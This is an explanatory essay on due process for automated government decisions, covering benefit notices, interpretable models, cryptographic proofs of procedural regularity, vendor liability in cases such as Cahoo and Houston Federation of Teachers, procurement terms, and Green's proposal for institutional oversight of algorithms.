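### Two notices for the same decision

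The case of the woman who stayed with her sister shows what a better notice could do. Suppose a programmer did exclude people staying with relatives, and the caseworker's entry is also out of date. The food stamp programme pays a maximum allotment minus 30% of the household's countable income. In this example, the figures are invented: the maximum is $200 a month, her countable income is $500 and the deduction for homelessness is $150.

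| Part of the notice | Bare notice | Full notice | What the full notice lets her dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | $50 a month from 1 May | $50 a month from 1 May | The amount |
| Data | None | "Staying with sister", entered by a named worker on 3 April after an interview | Whether she is still staying there |
| Rule | None | A person staying with a relative is not homeless | Whether the rule covers someone who has left |
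| Legal source | None | The definition of "homeless individual" in the Food Stamp Act | Whether the rule matches the Act, which allows for temporary stays of up to 90 days |
| Calculation | None | $200 minus 30% of $500, with no deduction for homelessness | The income, the arithmetic and the missing deduction |
| Deadline | None | 10 days to keep her present amount until a hearing, 90 days to request one | Any attempt to cut her payments or reject her appeal too early |
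| Route of appeal | A general telephone number | The hearings office, how to apply, how to see her file and where to find free legal help | The decision itself, before someone with the power to change it |

With the deduction, her countable income would fall to $350 and her food stamps would rise to $95 a month. With only the notice, she could complain that $50 is too little, but she would have no grounds for saying that it is wrong. At a hearing she might spend all her time describing how she lost the apartment, which nobody disputes.

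The full notice would let her correct the data, which might get her the extra $45, but the rule would stay in the program for everyone else staying with a relative. A legal aid lawyer who compared the rule with the Act would see that it was wrong for all of them. As Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out, a challenge to one decision can uncover systemic errors. But somebody then has to tell the programmers, and a claimant who has already won her money has little reason to do so. The full notice also requires careful reading, which many of the people in *Goldberg* could not have managed without help.

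### From fixed rules to predictions

A notice can quote the rule behind a decision only if such a rule exists. In *Big Data and Due Process*, Crawford and Schultz (2014) examine systems that infer things about people from large collections of data. A health insurer, for example, might predict from someone's data that they probably have a disease and refuse to cover them. Privacy law traditionally relies on telling people what data an organisation will collect and asking for their consent. That works poorly when nobody knows in advance what questions an analyst will use the data to answer.

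Crawford and Schultz therefore propose "procedural data due process", which would apply when someone uses the data to determine something about a particular person. They borrow from the American judge Henry Friendly, who in the 1970s listed eleven possible elements of a fair hearing. Many of them match what *Goldberg* required. Friendly did not think every case needed all eleven, and expected more of them when a person had more to lose.

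The constitutional duty of due process binds governments, so extending it to an insurer would require new law. For government systems, the proposal is useful because it would give people the right to contest a program's inference, such as a label of probable fraud, before it led to an investigation or a stopped payment. Someone labelled this way could show that the program had her income wrong, but she would find it harder to show that a 70% probability of fraud was mistaken, since she may be honest and still resemble people who committed fraud.

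Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to challenge decisions by AI, including decisions by private companies. American proposals had concentrated on audits and impact assessments of whole systems, while European data protection law already included a right to contest some automated decisions. Kaminski and Urban want both the individual right and oversight of systems. They describe four models, which differ in whether the law specifies procedures in detail or leaves them to a general standard, and in whether it gives the person only a process or a substantive right to a particular result.

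One existing scheme they examine is the American law on disputed credit card charges. A customer has 60 days to object in writing, and the card company has to acknowledge the objection within 30 days and resolve it within 90. Meanwhile, it cannot try to collect the disputed amount. Few people would call this a hearing, but it protects the customer during the dispute. George Eldridge had no such protection. A law that only requires a "meaningful" chance to contest a decision leaves the organisation to decide what that means until a court or regulator overrules it.

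### Garrett and interpretable models

Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, goes further. In Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (2026), he argues that a government cannot protect due process while relying on a "black box", a model that does not disclose how it reaches its output. He wants governments to use interpretable or "glass box" models instead, which show the factors they use and the weight of each. A simple example would be a scorecard that adds two points for a late income report and three for an unexplained bank deposit. A claimant with five points could see where they came from and contest the deposit.

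Garrett argues that the Constitution requires the government to give people meaningful notice before taking away their liberty or property, and that a black box gives them none. He adds that interpretable models perform just as well, so the government loses nothing by using them. In *The Right to a Glass Box*, Garrett and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2024) argue that the government should have to justify any departure from interpretable AI in criminal cases. In their work on forensics, they maintain that interpretable models can be more accurate than opaque ones.

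Duke Law describes the case of Francisco Arteaga, whom the police arrested for robbery after a facial recognition program matched his picture to surveillance footage. Arteaga asked for details of the program and the database behind the match. He won on appeal, but spent nearly four years in pretrial detention while fighting for the information.

The technical step seems more secure for benefits decisions than for facial recognition. An eligibility or fraud model mostly uses tables of facts such as income and household size, which suit a readable scorecard. The most accurate facial recognition programs use patterns in images that are hard to put into words. If a black box really were more accurate at some task, a court applying the *Mathews* test would have to weigh the reduction in errors against the poorer notice. Interpretability also does not guarantee adequate notice. Colorado's system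 applied written rules that a programmer could read, but claimants still received no usable reasons. Garrett does not treat readable models as sufficient, and says that governments could have avoided much suffering by testing their systems first.

### Coglianese and Lehr's objection

Other lawyers doubt that machine learning calls for much new law. In *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) argue that agencies can use it comfortably within existing legal limits, but that legality is only one test of whether they should. Their *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2018) argues that an agency can meet legal transparency requirements by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning.

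In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, Coglianese (2021) compares a model to a thermometer. An inspector who penalises a food company for storing perishable food at too high a temperature does not have to explain how the thermometer works, as long as it measures temperature accurately. Similarly, an agency could disclose its model's purpose and the kind of data it processes, then show that the results are at least as good as those of the existing process. American courts have never required exhaustive reasons, and they tend to defer to an agency's expertise on highly technical questions.

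Coglianese also thinks that automation may serve the purposes of administrative law better than officials do. The Veterans Administration adopted an algorithm to identify patients at high risk of suicide because it did this better than experienced psychiatrists. Algorithms may also improve democratic control. An agency that relies on thousands of officials cannot stop all of them from drifting away from what the legislature wanted, whereas a machine-learning model needs a goal that someone has specified mathematically. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai advise agencies to ask whether a tool is likely to outperform the status quo, including its human error and bias. This is a fair challenge, because defenders of due process sometimes write as though the alternative to a faulty program were a careful caseworker with plenty of time.

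The thermometer comparison works best where someone can check the output independently. An inspector can hold a second thermometer next to the first, and the Veterans Administration can eventually compare its predictions with what happened to its patients. No instrument can measure whether a woman who stayed with her sister is homeless under the Food Stamp Act. If an agency validates a model against its own officials' past decisions, the model may pass by repeating their mistakes. Predicting a risk also differs legally from interpreting a statute. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, so an agency that has coded its own reading of "homeless" can expect less deference than one that has built a forecasting model.

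Validation also concerns a model's results across many people, while a notice is for one of them. A model that is right 98% of the time may well be better than the officials it replaces, but a claimant still needs to know whether she is in the other 2%, and she cannot learn that from general information about the model's design. This matters less for the suicide model, because it directs help towards people and takes nothing away. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues more absolutely that nobody should induce vulnerable people to give up basic rights, even if some calculation shows they would be better off. That argument will not persuade someone who cares mainly about how many people get the right benefit. The point about individual errors should persuade them, because wrongly refused claimants who can see the reason also provide an easy way to find the model's faults.

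Coglianese defends only responsible automation, in which agencies audit and validate their systems and people can still reach a human who will listen. He worries that an automated state could lack empathy, and Coglianese and Lehr likewise want officials to keep ways of engaging with the public. Colorado's twenty-day pilot would not have met these conditions. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes the Trump administration's "Department of Government Efficiency" as combining mass layoffs of civil servants with rapid deployment of AI, which would leave fewer people to check the systems and respond to the public.

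## The case for binding developers

Agencies owe claimants notice, hearings and written reasons. These safeguards work only if somebody at the agency knows why the program reached its result, and often the people who know work for a contractor. Some scholars and lawyers therefore think a claimant's procedural rights will be ineffective until the people who build the system have duties too. Their proposals range from requiring technical proof that a program followed its rule to making developers liable under the Constitution.

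### The problem of many hands

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum wrote in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) that when many people contribute to a harmful result, it may be hard to find one whose conduct explains it. She called this the problem of many hands, a phrase that the political theorist Dennis Thompson had used about public officials. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, killing some of them. The software had errors, the manufacturer had dropped hardware safeguards from earlier models, and hospital staff had got used to the machine's frequent error messages.

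Nissenbaum saw other barriers to accountability. People treat bugs as inevitable and blame the computer, and software companies claim the rights of ownership over their software but disclaim liability for it. She wanted a clear standard of care for programmers, and strict liability, which makes a producer pay for the harm a defective product does even if nobody proves negligence.

In a case like Tennessee's, the policy staff, the programmer, the tester and the official who accepted the software might each honestly believe that the missing disability check was someone else's mistake. That does not excuse them all, since several people can be careless at once. But a hearing officer who hears only from the agency's representative is unlikely to find out which of them were careless.

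### An experiment in turning law into code

Citron inferred from Colorado's errors that programmers change policy when they translate it into code. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) observed this translation directly in *Code-ifying the Law*. They recruited 19 computer scientists, who were advanced students or recent graduates with some industry experience, and six law students. Five of the computer scientists worked alone, eight worked in pairs and six each worked with a law student, making 15 teams.

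Each team had up to five hours to build a web tool that would tell people whether part of the US Bankruptcy Code applied to them. The passage lists debts that bankruptcy does not cancel, including debts from fraud, child support and alimony. It also lists student loans, unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship". Part of the passage is clear, because courts agree that each debt has to be considered separately. "Undue hardship" is vague, and courts use two different tests for it.

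Even on the clear part, thirteen of the fifteen tools gave wrong or incomplete advice about the different kinds of debt. Several teams thought that people could escape a debt from fraud by becoming students. One programmer said this didn't seem right but seemed to be what the text meant. Other teams thought that anyone who had ever paid child support could not file for bankruptcy, so their tools stopped there and never mentioned relief from student loans. One of the nine teams without a law student and one of the six teams with a law student got the structure right. These numbers are too small to show whether a lawyer helps a little, but they suggest that adding one is not enough.

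The law students mostly understood the passage, but the code did not reflect their understanding. Most of them wrote an outline or drew a flowchart for their partner, often without saying what should happen to someone with several debts. The programmers then treated the document as final, even when the law student tried to correct it aloud. In half of these teams, the law student took no part in testing. In the one team that succeeded, the law student asked how the code worked, the programmer asked about the court cases, and the final instructions were close to code.

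Six of the nine teams without a law student copied the phrase "undue hardship" onto the screen and left users to decide whether it described them. Two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one left out the exception, so its tool treated every student loan as impossible to cancel. Five of the six mixed teams used a stricter test than the courts do, because a strict test is easier to code. Many of the law students replaced a "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people above it and let debtors keep a few comforts, such as a television or a pet.

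Fifteen of the 19 programmers were willing to let court clerks record their tool's output as the official outcome of a case, but none of the six law students were.

The experiment extends Citron's claim beyond what the Colorado case could show. Most of the mistakes came in the part of the law that works like a fixed rule, which is the kind of law she thought safest to automate. The vague part became harsher, though nobody intended that. However, the participants were new to legal software and worked for an afternoon, and Escher and colleagues warn against generalising to commercial projects with large budgets and long timetables. There is some evidence that the division of labour is real. *Catala* (2021), which introduces a programming language for legislation, reports that lawyers in French agencies write a detailed specification and programmers code it, often without looking at the statute.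 The paper recommends that lawyers and programmers work side by side on one document containing both the legal text and the code.

### Proving that the agency followed its rule

In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) want developers to build systems that produce evidence about their own decisions. They doubt that publishing source code, one of Citron's remedies, would achieve much. Few people can read code, and even experts struggle to predict from it what a program will do. In machine learning, the code shows how the system learns but not the rule it has learned. Publishing the rule for selecting tax audits would help tax cheats, and someone who reads the published rule still cannot tell whether officials used it in her case.

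The paper's first aim is to let an agency prove procedural regularity, in other words that it applied one rule, fixed in advance, to everyone. Anybody with the rule and the data should also be able to reproduce the result. The method relies on two tools from cryptography. A commitment is the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. The agency computes a short string from a file and publishes it, which reveals nothing about the file but makes it practically impossible to substitute another one later. A zero-knowledge proof lets somebody prove a statement about hidden information without revealing the information. An agency would use them as follows:

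1. Before deciding any cases, it commits to its rule, in the form of the program, and publishes the commitment somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper.
2. When it decides a case, it commits to the data it used and to the result.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the rule in the first envelope, applied to the data in the second, gives the result in the third.
4. Anyone can check the proof, and can also check that every decision refers to the same commitment to the rule.
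5. If a claimant sues, the court can order the agency to open the envelopes, if necessary in confidence, and confirm that the contents match.

If an agency refuses to open an envelope or has lost the key, the court can assume the worst about its contents, as American courts may do when a party destroys evidence.

The fraud scorecard described earlier gave points for a late income report and an unexplained bank deposit. Suppose the agency investigates anyone with four points or more and wants to keep the points secret. It can commit to a number of points by picking a random key, multiplying 2 to the power of the points by 3 to the power of the key, dividing the product by 23 and publishing the remainder. This is a toy version of a standard commitment scheme, not an example from Kroll and colleagues.

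| Item | Secret points | Secret key | Calculation | Published remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late income report | 2 | 4 | 2² × 3⁴ = 324 | 2 |
| Unexplained deposit | 3 | 6 | 2³ × 3⁶ = 5,832 | 13 |

Months later the agency investigates a woman whose file contains both items. It tells her that she scored 5 and that the two keys add up to 10. She multiplies the published remainders, 2 × 13 = 26, and divides by 23, which leaves a remainder of 3. She then calculates 2⁵ × 3¹⁰ = 1,889,568 and divides that by 23, which also leaves 3. Her score therefore came from the points the agency fixed in advance, although she still does not know how many each item carries. If officials had changed the points after seeing her file, they would have had to find a false key to make the remainders match. This is easy with numbers this small but practically impossible in real schemes, which use numbers hundreds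 of digits long. In this simplified version, a person whose file contained only a late report would learn that it carries two points. A full zero-knowledge proof could show that a score had reached the threshold without disclosing the score or the points for each item.

If the deposit was a birthday present from her sister, and benefits law requires the agency to ignore gifts, then the agency's rule is unlawful. Every check still succeeds, because the agency did apply that rule to the data it had. The checks would also succeed if the bank had sent someone else's records. Kroll and colleagues state that verifying a program against its specification does not show that the specification is lawful or good policy. In Colorado, their method could have proved that the state applied its rules consistently, even though the rules were incorrect.

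Developers can extend the method a little beyond regularity. A proof can show that a rule uses certain data only for certain purposes, or that a person's score would have been the same if their sex had been different. It can also cover random selection, where an official could otherwise easily rerun a program until it picks the person he has in mind. Kroll and colleagues propose that the program derive every random choice from a single starting number, built from several sources, such as an outside body, an earlier commitment by the agency and the person affected.

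This technique is more elaborate than a claimant needs for most benefit decisions. The eligibility rules are supposed to be public law, so the agency has no good reason to hide them, and she would learn more from a published rule and an ordinary audit trail than from proof that some hidden rule was applied. The technique is better suited to fraud scores and tax audits, where there is a reason for secrecy. In either case, the system has to be designed from the start to produce the evidence. Kroll and colleagues stress that the tools available during construction are far more powerful than anything an agency can add afterwards, which is perhaps their best argument for putting the duty on the developer.

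### Auditing inside the company

A program can apply a bad rule correctly, so someone has to question the rule before release. Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, designed an internal audit for this purpose in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). Outside auditors usually start work after a system is in use, and companies can refuse them the code and the data. Employees outside the development team can examine both while there is still time to change the product.

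The audit has five stages. In scoping, the auditors ask whom the system's intended use could harm and compare that use with the organisation's stated principles. In mapping, they identify who is involved in building the system and start a list of the ways it could fail, a technique borrowed from safety engineering. Next they collect documents, including "datasheets" that describe the data and "model cards" that report how well a model performs for different groups. Then they test the system, partly by trying to make it fail, and rank each risk by likelihood and severity. In the last stage, reflection, they compare the results with what they expected and draw up a plan for reducing the risks, which can lead to a decision not to release the system.

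One product of the audit is a design history file, which collects the records of how the team developed the system. The idea comes from medical device regulation, and it directly addresses the problem of many hands. A file showing who approved the list of eligibility categories, and on what advice, would let an investigator trace a missing disability check to a specific meeting or document.

The auditors still work for the company, which decides whether to act on their findings and whether anyone outside sees them. This is not yet accountability by Bovens's definition. Raji and colleagues present internal audits as a complement to external ones, partly because outside auditors could examine the documents they produce. Makers of medical devices keep a design history because inspectors can ask for it. A software contractor would need a similar reason to keep such records, from a regulator or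 a customer.

Sonia Katyal, a law professor at Berkeley, also looks for accountability inside companies. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), she observes that proprietary algorithms are hard to scrutinize and that American legislators were reluctant to act. She proposes codes of conduct, impact statements and stronger protection for whistleblowers. A 2016 federal law already gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected breach of the law. An employee who knows that a program ignores a legal exception could use this protection. But it only helps if someone notices the fault and is brave enough to report it, and participants in the bankruptcy experiment did not notice their own errors.

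### Trade secrets and Houston's teachers

A company's right to keep its methods secret can conflict with due process. The school district in Houston, Texas, rated its teachers partly with a "value-added" score, which estimates a teacher's effect by comparing pupils' test results with those predicted from their earlier tests. The software company SAS Institute calculated the scores and treated its method as a trade secret. Low scores could contribute to a teacher's dismissal, and the teachers' union sued.

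In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court found that the teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. The district did not verify the scores. The teachers' expert got limited access to the company's material but could not reproduce the scores. Even a known mistake was hard to fix, because the district said that correcting one teacher's data would mean rerunning the whole analysis, at considerable cost, and would change other teachers' scores.

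The ruling was narrower than some accounts suggest. The court let the teachers' procedural due process claim go to trial without deciding it, and rejected their other constitutional arguments, including the argument that the scores were too unreliable to use at all. The district settled later in 2017, before any trial took place, and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores that nobody could verify.

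People who want to impose duties on developers often cite the case, but it also supports a rival view. The court did not order SAS to reveal anything. It said that when an agency makes high-stakes decisions with secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the right remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone. If agencies cannot lawfully use a system that nobody can check, vendors have a commercial reason to make their systems checkable, even if no law requires them to.

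How well litigation works depends on who can sue. Houston's teachers had legally protected jobs, a union and an expert witness. Someone disputing $45 a month in food stamps has none of these. The settlement also bound only one school district, and SAS remained free to sell the same product to others.

### Whether the Constitution reaches a vendor

Suing the vendor is more direct, but the constitutional duty of due process binds only governments. Americans normally sue over violations of constitutional rights under a statute called section 1983, which requires the defendant to be a "state actor", meaning someone whose conduct the law can fairly treat as the state's own.

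A private company can become a state actor by performing a public function, but only if governments alone have traditionally performed it. The Oklahoma Bar Journal (2025) points out that this test comes close to contradicting itself, because a private company's doing the job suggests that the job isn't exclusively public. According to a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, a 2019 Supreme Court decision about public-access television channels confirmed that very few functions qualify, such as running elections. The summary adds that a private body can also become a state actor if the government outsources a constitutional obligation to it. The Constitution doesn't require a state to pay unemployment benefit, but it does require the state to give people notice before taking the benefit away. A lawyer could argue that a vendor whose software writes and sends those notices has taken over part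 of that obligation.

Courts also treat companies as state actors when the state has compelled their conduct or is closely entangled in it. Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz rely partly on this idea in *AI Systems as State Actors* (2019). In the lawsuits they examined over government algorithms, officials often could not explain the systems they were defending, because agencies had handed over decisions without keeping anyone who understood how those decisions were made. The vendors who could explain the systems were usually not defendants.

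Crawford and Schultz argue that courts should use existing tests to hold an AI vendor liable for constitutional violations, alongside the agency, when the vendor's system does work that an official would otherwise do and directly shapes the decision. Liability would give the company best able to prevent an error a financial reason to do so. Crawford and Schultz accept that selling something to the government does not make a company part of it. A firm that supplies a spreadsheet, for example, leaves the decision with the official who uses it.

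The line between a tool and a decision-maker may be hard to draw in practice. A vendor that codes an agency's unlawful manual word for word has arguably only done what it was told, while one that fills the gaps in a vague manual has made policy. Most systems involve some of both. A company also isn't liable merely because it is a state actor. In *Ochoa v. Public Consulting Group* (2022), a federal appeals court held that two companies involved in running a payroll system for the state of Washington were state actors, but the claim against them failed because the plaintiff had not alleged enough to show a denial of due process.

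### The vendors in the Michigan case

The fullest test of the state-action argument so far is a lawsuit that claimants filed in March 2017 over the automated system Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud. The defendants included agency staff and three contractors: FAST Enterprises, CSG Government Solutions and SAS, which produced the Houston scores.

In 2018 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*. It decided that FAST and CSG were state actors and let some of the claims proceed. In March 2021 it refused both companies judgment without a trial, except on the claims of one plaintiff. They asked it to reconsider, arguing that it had overlooked their argument that they were private parties. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enters. LLC* (2022), the court admitted the oversight but said it made no difference,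 because the evidence showed that the agency was "entwined" with the companies' decision to develop a system that denied claimants due process. By then SAS was no longer a defendant.

FAST also argued that it had not caused the violation. One of the main complaints was about the questionnaires the system sent to people it flagged as suspicious. According to FindLaw's text of *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a team of agency staff drafted many of the forms. The trial court thought FAST's part in writing them was uncertain enough to need a trial. The company and the agency could each blame the other, which is the problem Nissenbaum described.

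The case had also shrunk to four plaintiffs, because the trial court refused to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected. In June 2023 the federal appeals court dismissed the claims against the last two agency supervisors because they had qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. None of the four plaintiffs had lost ongoing benefits. The state had sent them notices and offered appeals months or years before it collected money from them, so *Goldberg* did not clearly apply. The court did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional.

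According to the appeals court's opinion, the claims against two private defendants "remain pending". More than six years after the lawsuit began, the courts had held that the vendors could be sued as state actors but had not held that they violated anyone's rights. The appeals court's decision did not clear the vendors, because it rested on an immunity that the supervisors had claimed for themselves. But its account of the facts would help the vendors at a trial, because they could argue that these plaintiffs had notice and a chance to appeal before losing anything.

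The rulings show that Crawford and Schultz's theory can persuade a court, but it looks like a weak way to change what developers do. A company that faces four plaintiffs has much less to lose than one that faces everyone accused through its software. A programmer working on a similar system in 2018 would also have learned nothing definite from the case by 2023.

### Duties by contract

Ordinary negligence law applies to private companies without any argument about state action, but American courts can be reluctant to extend it to contractors. The Missouri Supreme Court ordered a trial court to dismiss negligence claims against Tyler Technologies, a company that sells software and services to local governments. BCLP (2024), the law firm that represented Tyler, reports the concern that the company would otherwise owe duties to an unknown number of property owners in the county. Contractors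 might then stop bidding for such work because they would have obligations to outsiders that they would never have accepted voluntarily.

A contract is a way of getting them to accept such obligations voluntarily. Legislatures can also impose duties on developers by statute, but an agency does not have to wait for one before it writes better terms. Four kinds of term would deal with most of the failures described so far:

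- **Access.** The agency, its auditors, hearing officers and courts can examine the code, the specification and the test results, and the vendor gives up any right to withhold them as trade secrets in an appeal.
- **Logs.** The agency owns the audit trail and can read it without the vendor's help.
- **Testing.** The agency pays only when the software has passed independent tests of the kind that Citron proposed.
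- **Liability.** The vendor corrects its errors at its own expense and contributes to the cost of repaying the people they harmed.

Amsterdam has put something like the first of these into its standard terms for buying algorithmic systems. The city distinguishes three kinds of information: the technical information that an auditor needs, such as code; information about the system's purpose and design, which the city can share more widely; and the explanation that a resident should get of a particular decision. This is a sensible way to avoid many disputes about trade secrets, because a resident seldom needs the code and an auditor can read it in confidence.

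As a rule, only the parties to a contract can enforce it, so a claimant could not sue over a missing audit trail unless the contract said that the term was for her benefit. If the agency loses interest in enforcing such a term, the vendor can ignore it. The term becomes an enforceable procedure, in the sense used here, only if someone outside the agency can require the vendor to comply.

Agencies have often bought systems without securing even basic rights. Brauneis and Goodman (2018), in *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City*, sent 42 public records requests to governments in 23 states about six kinds of predictive program. They learned little about how most of the programs worked, because governments had not required vendors to produce proper records, had not insisted on the right to disclose existing records, or ran into vendors' claims of confidentiality. Mulligan and Bamberger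 (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, suggest that this happens because agencies treat acquiring a machine-learning system like buying office equipment, and so skip the expert advice and public participation they would expect when making policy. The vendor then makes the policy choices by default.

Escher and colleagues, citing Citron's work, note that contractors often leave testing out of their proposals to submit a lower bid. An agency that chooses on price will therefore tend to pick the company that plans to test least. Requiring every bidder to include the same tests would fix this, provided that someone at the agency can write them.

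In *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at Bristol, argues that regulating AI through contracts is largely an illusion. Public buyers lack the technical skills to turn a principle such as fairness into a contractual requirement, so they rely on the industry's own standards. They also have a conflict of interest, because the department that checks the system is usually the one that wants to use it. A department has little reason, for example, to enforce a testing clause against a vendor whose software is reducing its spending on benefits.

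Some of these weaknesses look fixable. The states that buy eligibility software from Deloitte could write common terms and share the cost of testing, which would give them more expertise and bargaining power than any has alone. But the conflict of interest would remain, however many states joined. Sanchez-Graells therefore proposes that an independent public authority, rather than the buyer, decide whether a department may use a system at all.

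## The case for proof before use, and for refusing some uses

The independent authority that Sanchez-Graells proposes would judge a system before it affected anyone. Most other remedies come later, since a hearing follows a decision and a developer pays damages after the harm. Ethical principles can apply earlier, but nobody can use them to stop a launch. Some scholars therefore want agencies to prove that a system is suitable before they use it, and to go without it if they can't. These scholars disagree about how often anyone could prove this, and Penn would keep software out of certain decisions however well it performed.

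### Green's institutional oversight

Many governments allow algorithms in serious decisions as long as an official has the final word. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people cannot reliably do the checking these policies expect. He also thinks the policies put the blame on the wrong people. Police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition program produced a false match. The companies behind the program and the police chief both blamed the officers who used it, although the chief had admitted the program was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the detective in the case, because they put a poorly tested program into use in a city with a large Black population when such programs were known to do badly on Black faces.

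For high-stakes decisions, Green would replace this reliance on the final official with two-stage institutional oversight. In the first stage, the agency writes a report explaining why the algorithm should be used in the decision at all. He thinks some uses, including police facial recognition and predictive policing (forecasting who will commit crimes, or where), cannot be justified because they violate basic rights however accurate the algorithm is. Whether other uses are justified depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. An algorithm is trustworthy if rigorous tests on the actual task show that it is accurate and fair, and if outsiders can inspect its code, its training data and how it was developed. Algorithms whose mistakes would do more harm must meet a higher standard.

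| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm makes most or all of the decision | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

Tennessee's Medicaid software probably belongs in the top left. Checking a list of eligibility categories takes little discretion, but the software did it badly. If the state corrected and tested it, the software could move to the bottom left, so Green's scheme does not rule out automated eligibility checks. Deciding what counts as "undue hardship" in bankruptcy law belongs on the right, where even an excellent program should not decide alone. The two columns are harder to tell apart in practice than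 in the table. Deciding whether someone is homeless can require judgment even though it looks like applying a rule, for example when a woman has spent two weeks at her sister's.

The report must also show that officials make better decisions with the algorithm than without it. Officials may ignore an accurate algorithm when it is right and follow it when it is wrong, so accuracy alone is not enough. Green wants developers to start with cheap experiments on ordinary people, which can reveal obvious problems, and then to test the practitioners who would use the system. For a fraud score, an agency could give caseworkers old files whose outcomes it already knows, attach scores that include some misleading ones, and compare their decisions with those of colleagues who saw no scores. If the scores did not help, the agency would have to drop the plan. If it launched the system, it would have to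 keep monitoring how caseworkers used the scores, since people's use of an algorithm can change over time. None of the policies Green examined required such tests before use.

In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the system. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A city department that wants surveillance technology must report on the technology's proposed uses and impacts, and the city council discusses the report at an open meeting before voting. State and federal agencies could use the notice-and-comment procedure that already applies to new regulations. Some governments require impact assessments but leave the final decision to the agency, whereas Green would give someone outside the agency the power to reject the system.

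The value of that power depends on the people who hold it. Welfare claimants are a minority and often an unpopular one, so a council that wants to save money might approve a system that treats them badly. Green admits that involving the public properly is an unsolved problem. The agency also writes its own justification, and its staff may not have the skills to test a vendor's claims. A person subject to a bad system would still need a hearing, even if their fellow citizens had voted for it.

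### Expertise and delegated power

Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, argue that agencies undermine the justification for their power when they hand their judgement to software. The US Constitution gives the power to make laws to Congress, which passes much of it on to agencies. The Supreme Court has allowed this because modern government is too complicated for a legislature to run in detail. Agencies can build up expertise, adapt when circumstances change and take account of individual cases. An agency gives up these qualities when it relies on software its staff can neither explain nor adjust, and Congress then has no more reason to delegate power to the agency than to the software company.

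This argument goes beyond Citron's earlier one for due process. Even if every claimant received perfect notice and a prompt hearing, the agency would still have lost the expertise that justified its existence.

The main example comes from Arkansas, where until 2016 nurses visited disabled Medicaid recipients, went through a 286-question survey with them and decided how many hours of home care they needed, up to 56 a week. The state then let an algorithm set the hours. The algorithm treated a person whose foot had been amputated as having no foot problems. The people who sued had lost an average of 43% of their hours. The algorithm's designer, Brant Fries, worked through one woman's case by hand at the trial and found a mistake that the state had missed. He accepted that there were probably others but had no systematic way to find them. A federal judge barred the state from automating these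 decisions until it could explain them. A state judge later stopped the system because the agency had not said, when it consulted the public on the new rule, that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgement.

An agency that writes its own software can have the same problem. Idaho's health agency built a tool to set budgets for disabled people's care. More than 18% of the records it was based on contained incomplete or unbelievable information, and the agency knew up to 15% of recipients would not get enough money. When lawyers questioned the staff about how the tool worked, each said somebody else was responsible.

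Coglianese and Lehr see less of a problem with delegating to algorithms. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and they think an algorithm's mathematical goal ensures that there is one. Calo and Citron doubt that a mathematical goal has much in common with an intelligible principle. They add that a delegation can pass the legal test even when there is no longer a good reason for it. Coglianese could answer with his thermometer example, since an inspector's expertise includes knowing that an instrument works but need not include knowing how. That seems right, but it would not have helped Arkansas, where officials knew neither how their algorithm worked nor whether it did.

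Calo and Citron think agencies turned to automation largely because legislatures underfunded them. They don't want to abolish agencies or keep them from using technology, but they would have agencies adopt software only where it adds to the qualities that justify delegating power to agencies. One of their examples is a system that researchers built with the police in Charlotte, North Carolina, to identify officers at risk of misconduct. Another is computer modelling of a policy's likely effects, which leaves the decision to officials. They concede that the line between good and bad uses is hard to draw, and that officials may trust a faulty model too much.

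They also point out that the evidence has limits. Cases that reach court are presumably among the worst, although similar failures may have gone unnoticed elsewhere. The argument is also more useful to a legislator than to a claimant's lawyer, because it is an objection to an agency's authority in general and does not show that any particular decision was wrong.

### Challenging a system before it does harm

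Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, complain that Americans' rights against government algorithms take effect only after harm has occurred. Their alternative draws on Protestant writers of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, such as Theodore Beza and Johannes Althusius, who held that rulers get their authority from an agreement with their people. On this view, a system that does the work of government needs authorisation from the people through their representatives. Bodies such as tribal governments and tenant councils could accept or refuse a system within their own domains, and individuals could resist one that intruded on their conscience.

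American courts already let people challenge some government actions before suffering any harm, if they face a credible threat of punishment. Mei and Broyde think a credible threat of interference should be enough to challenge an algorithm. Under that rule, a lawyer in Tennessee who discovered the missing check for disability could have sued before the state sent out any letters.

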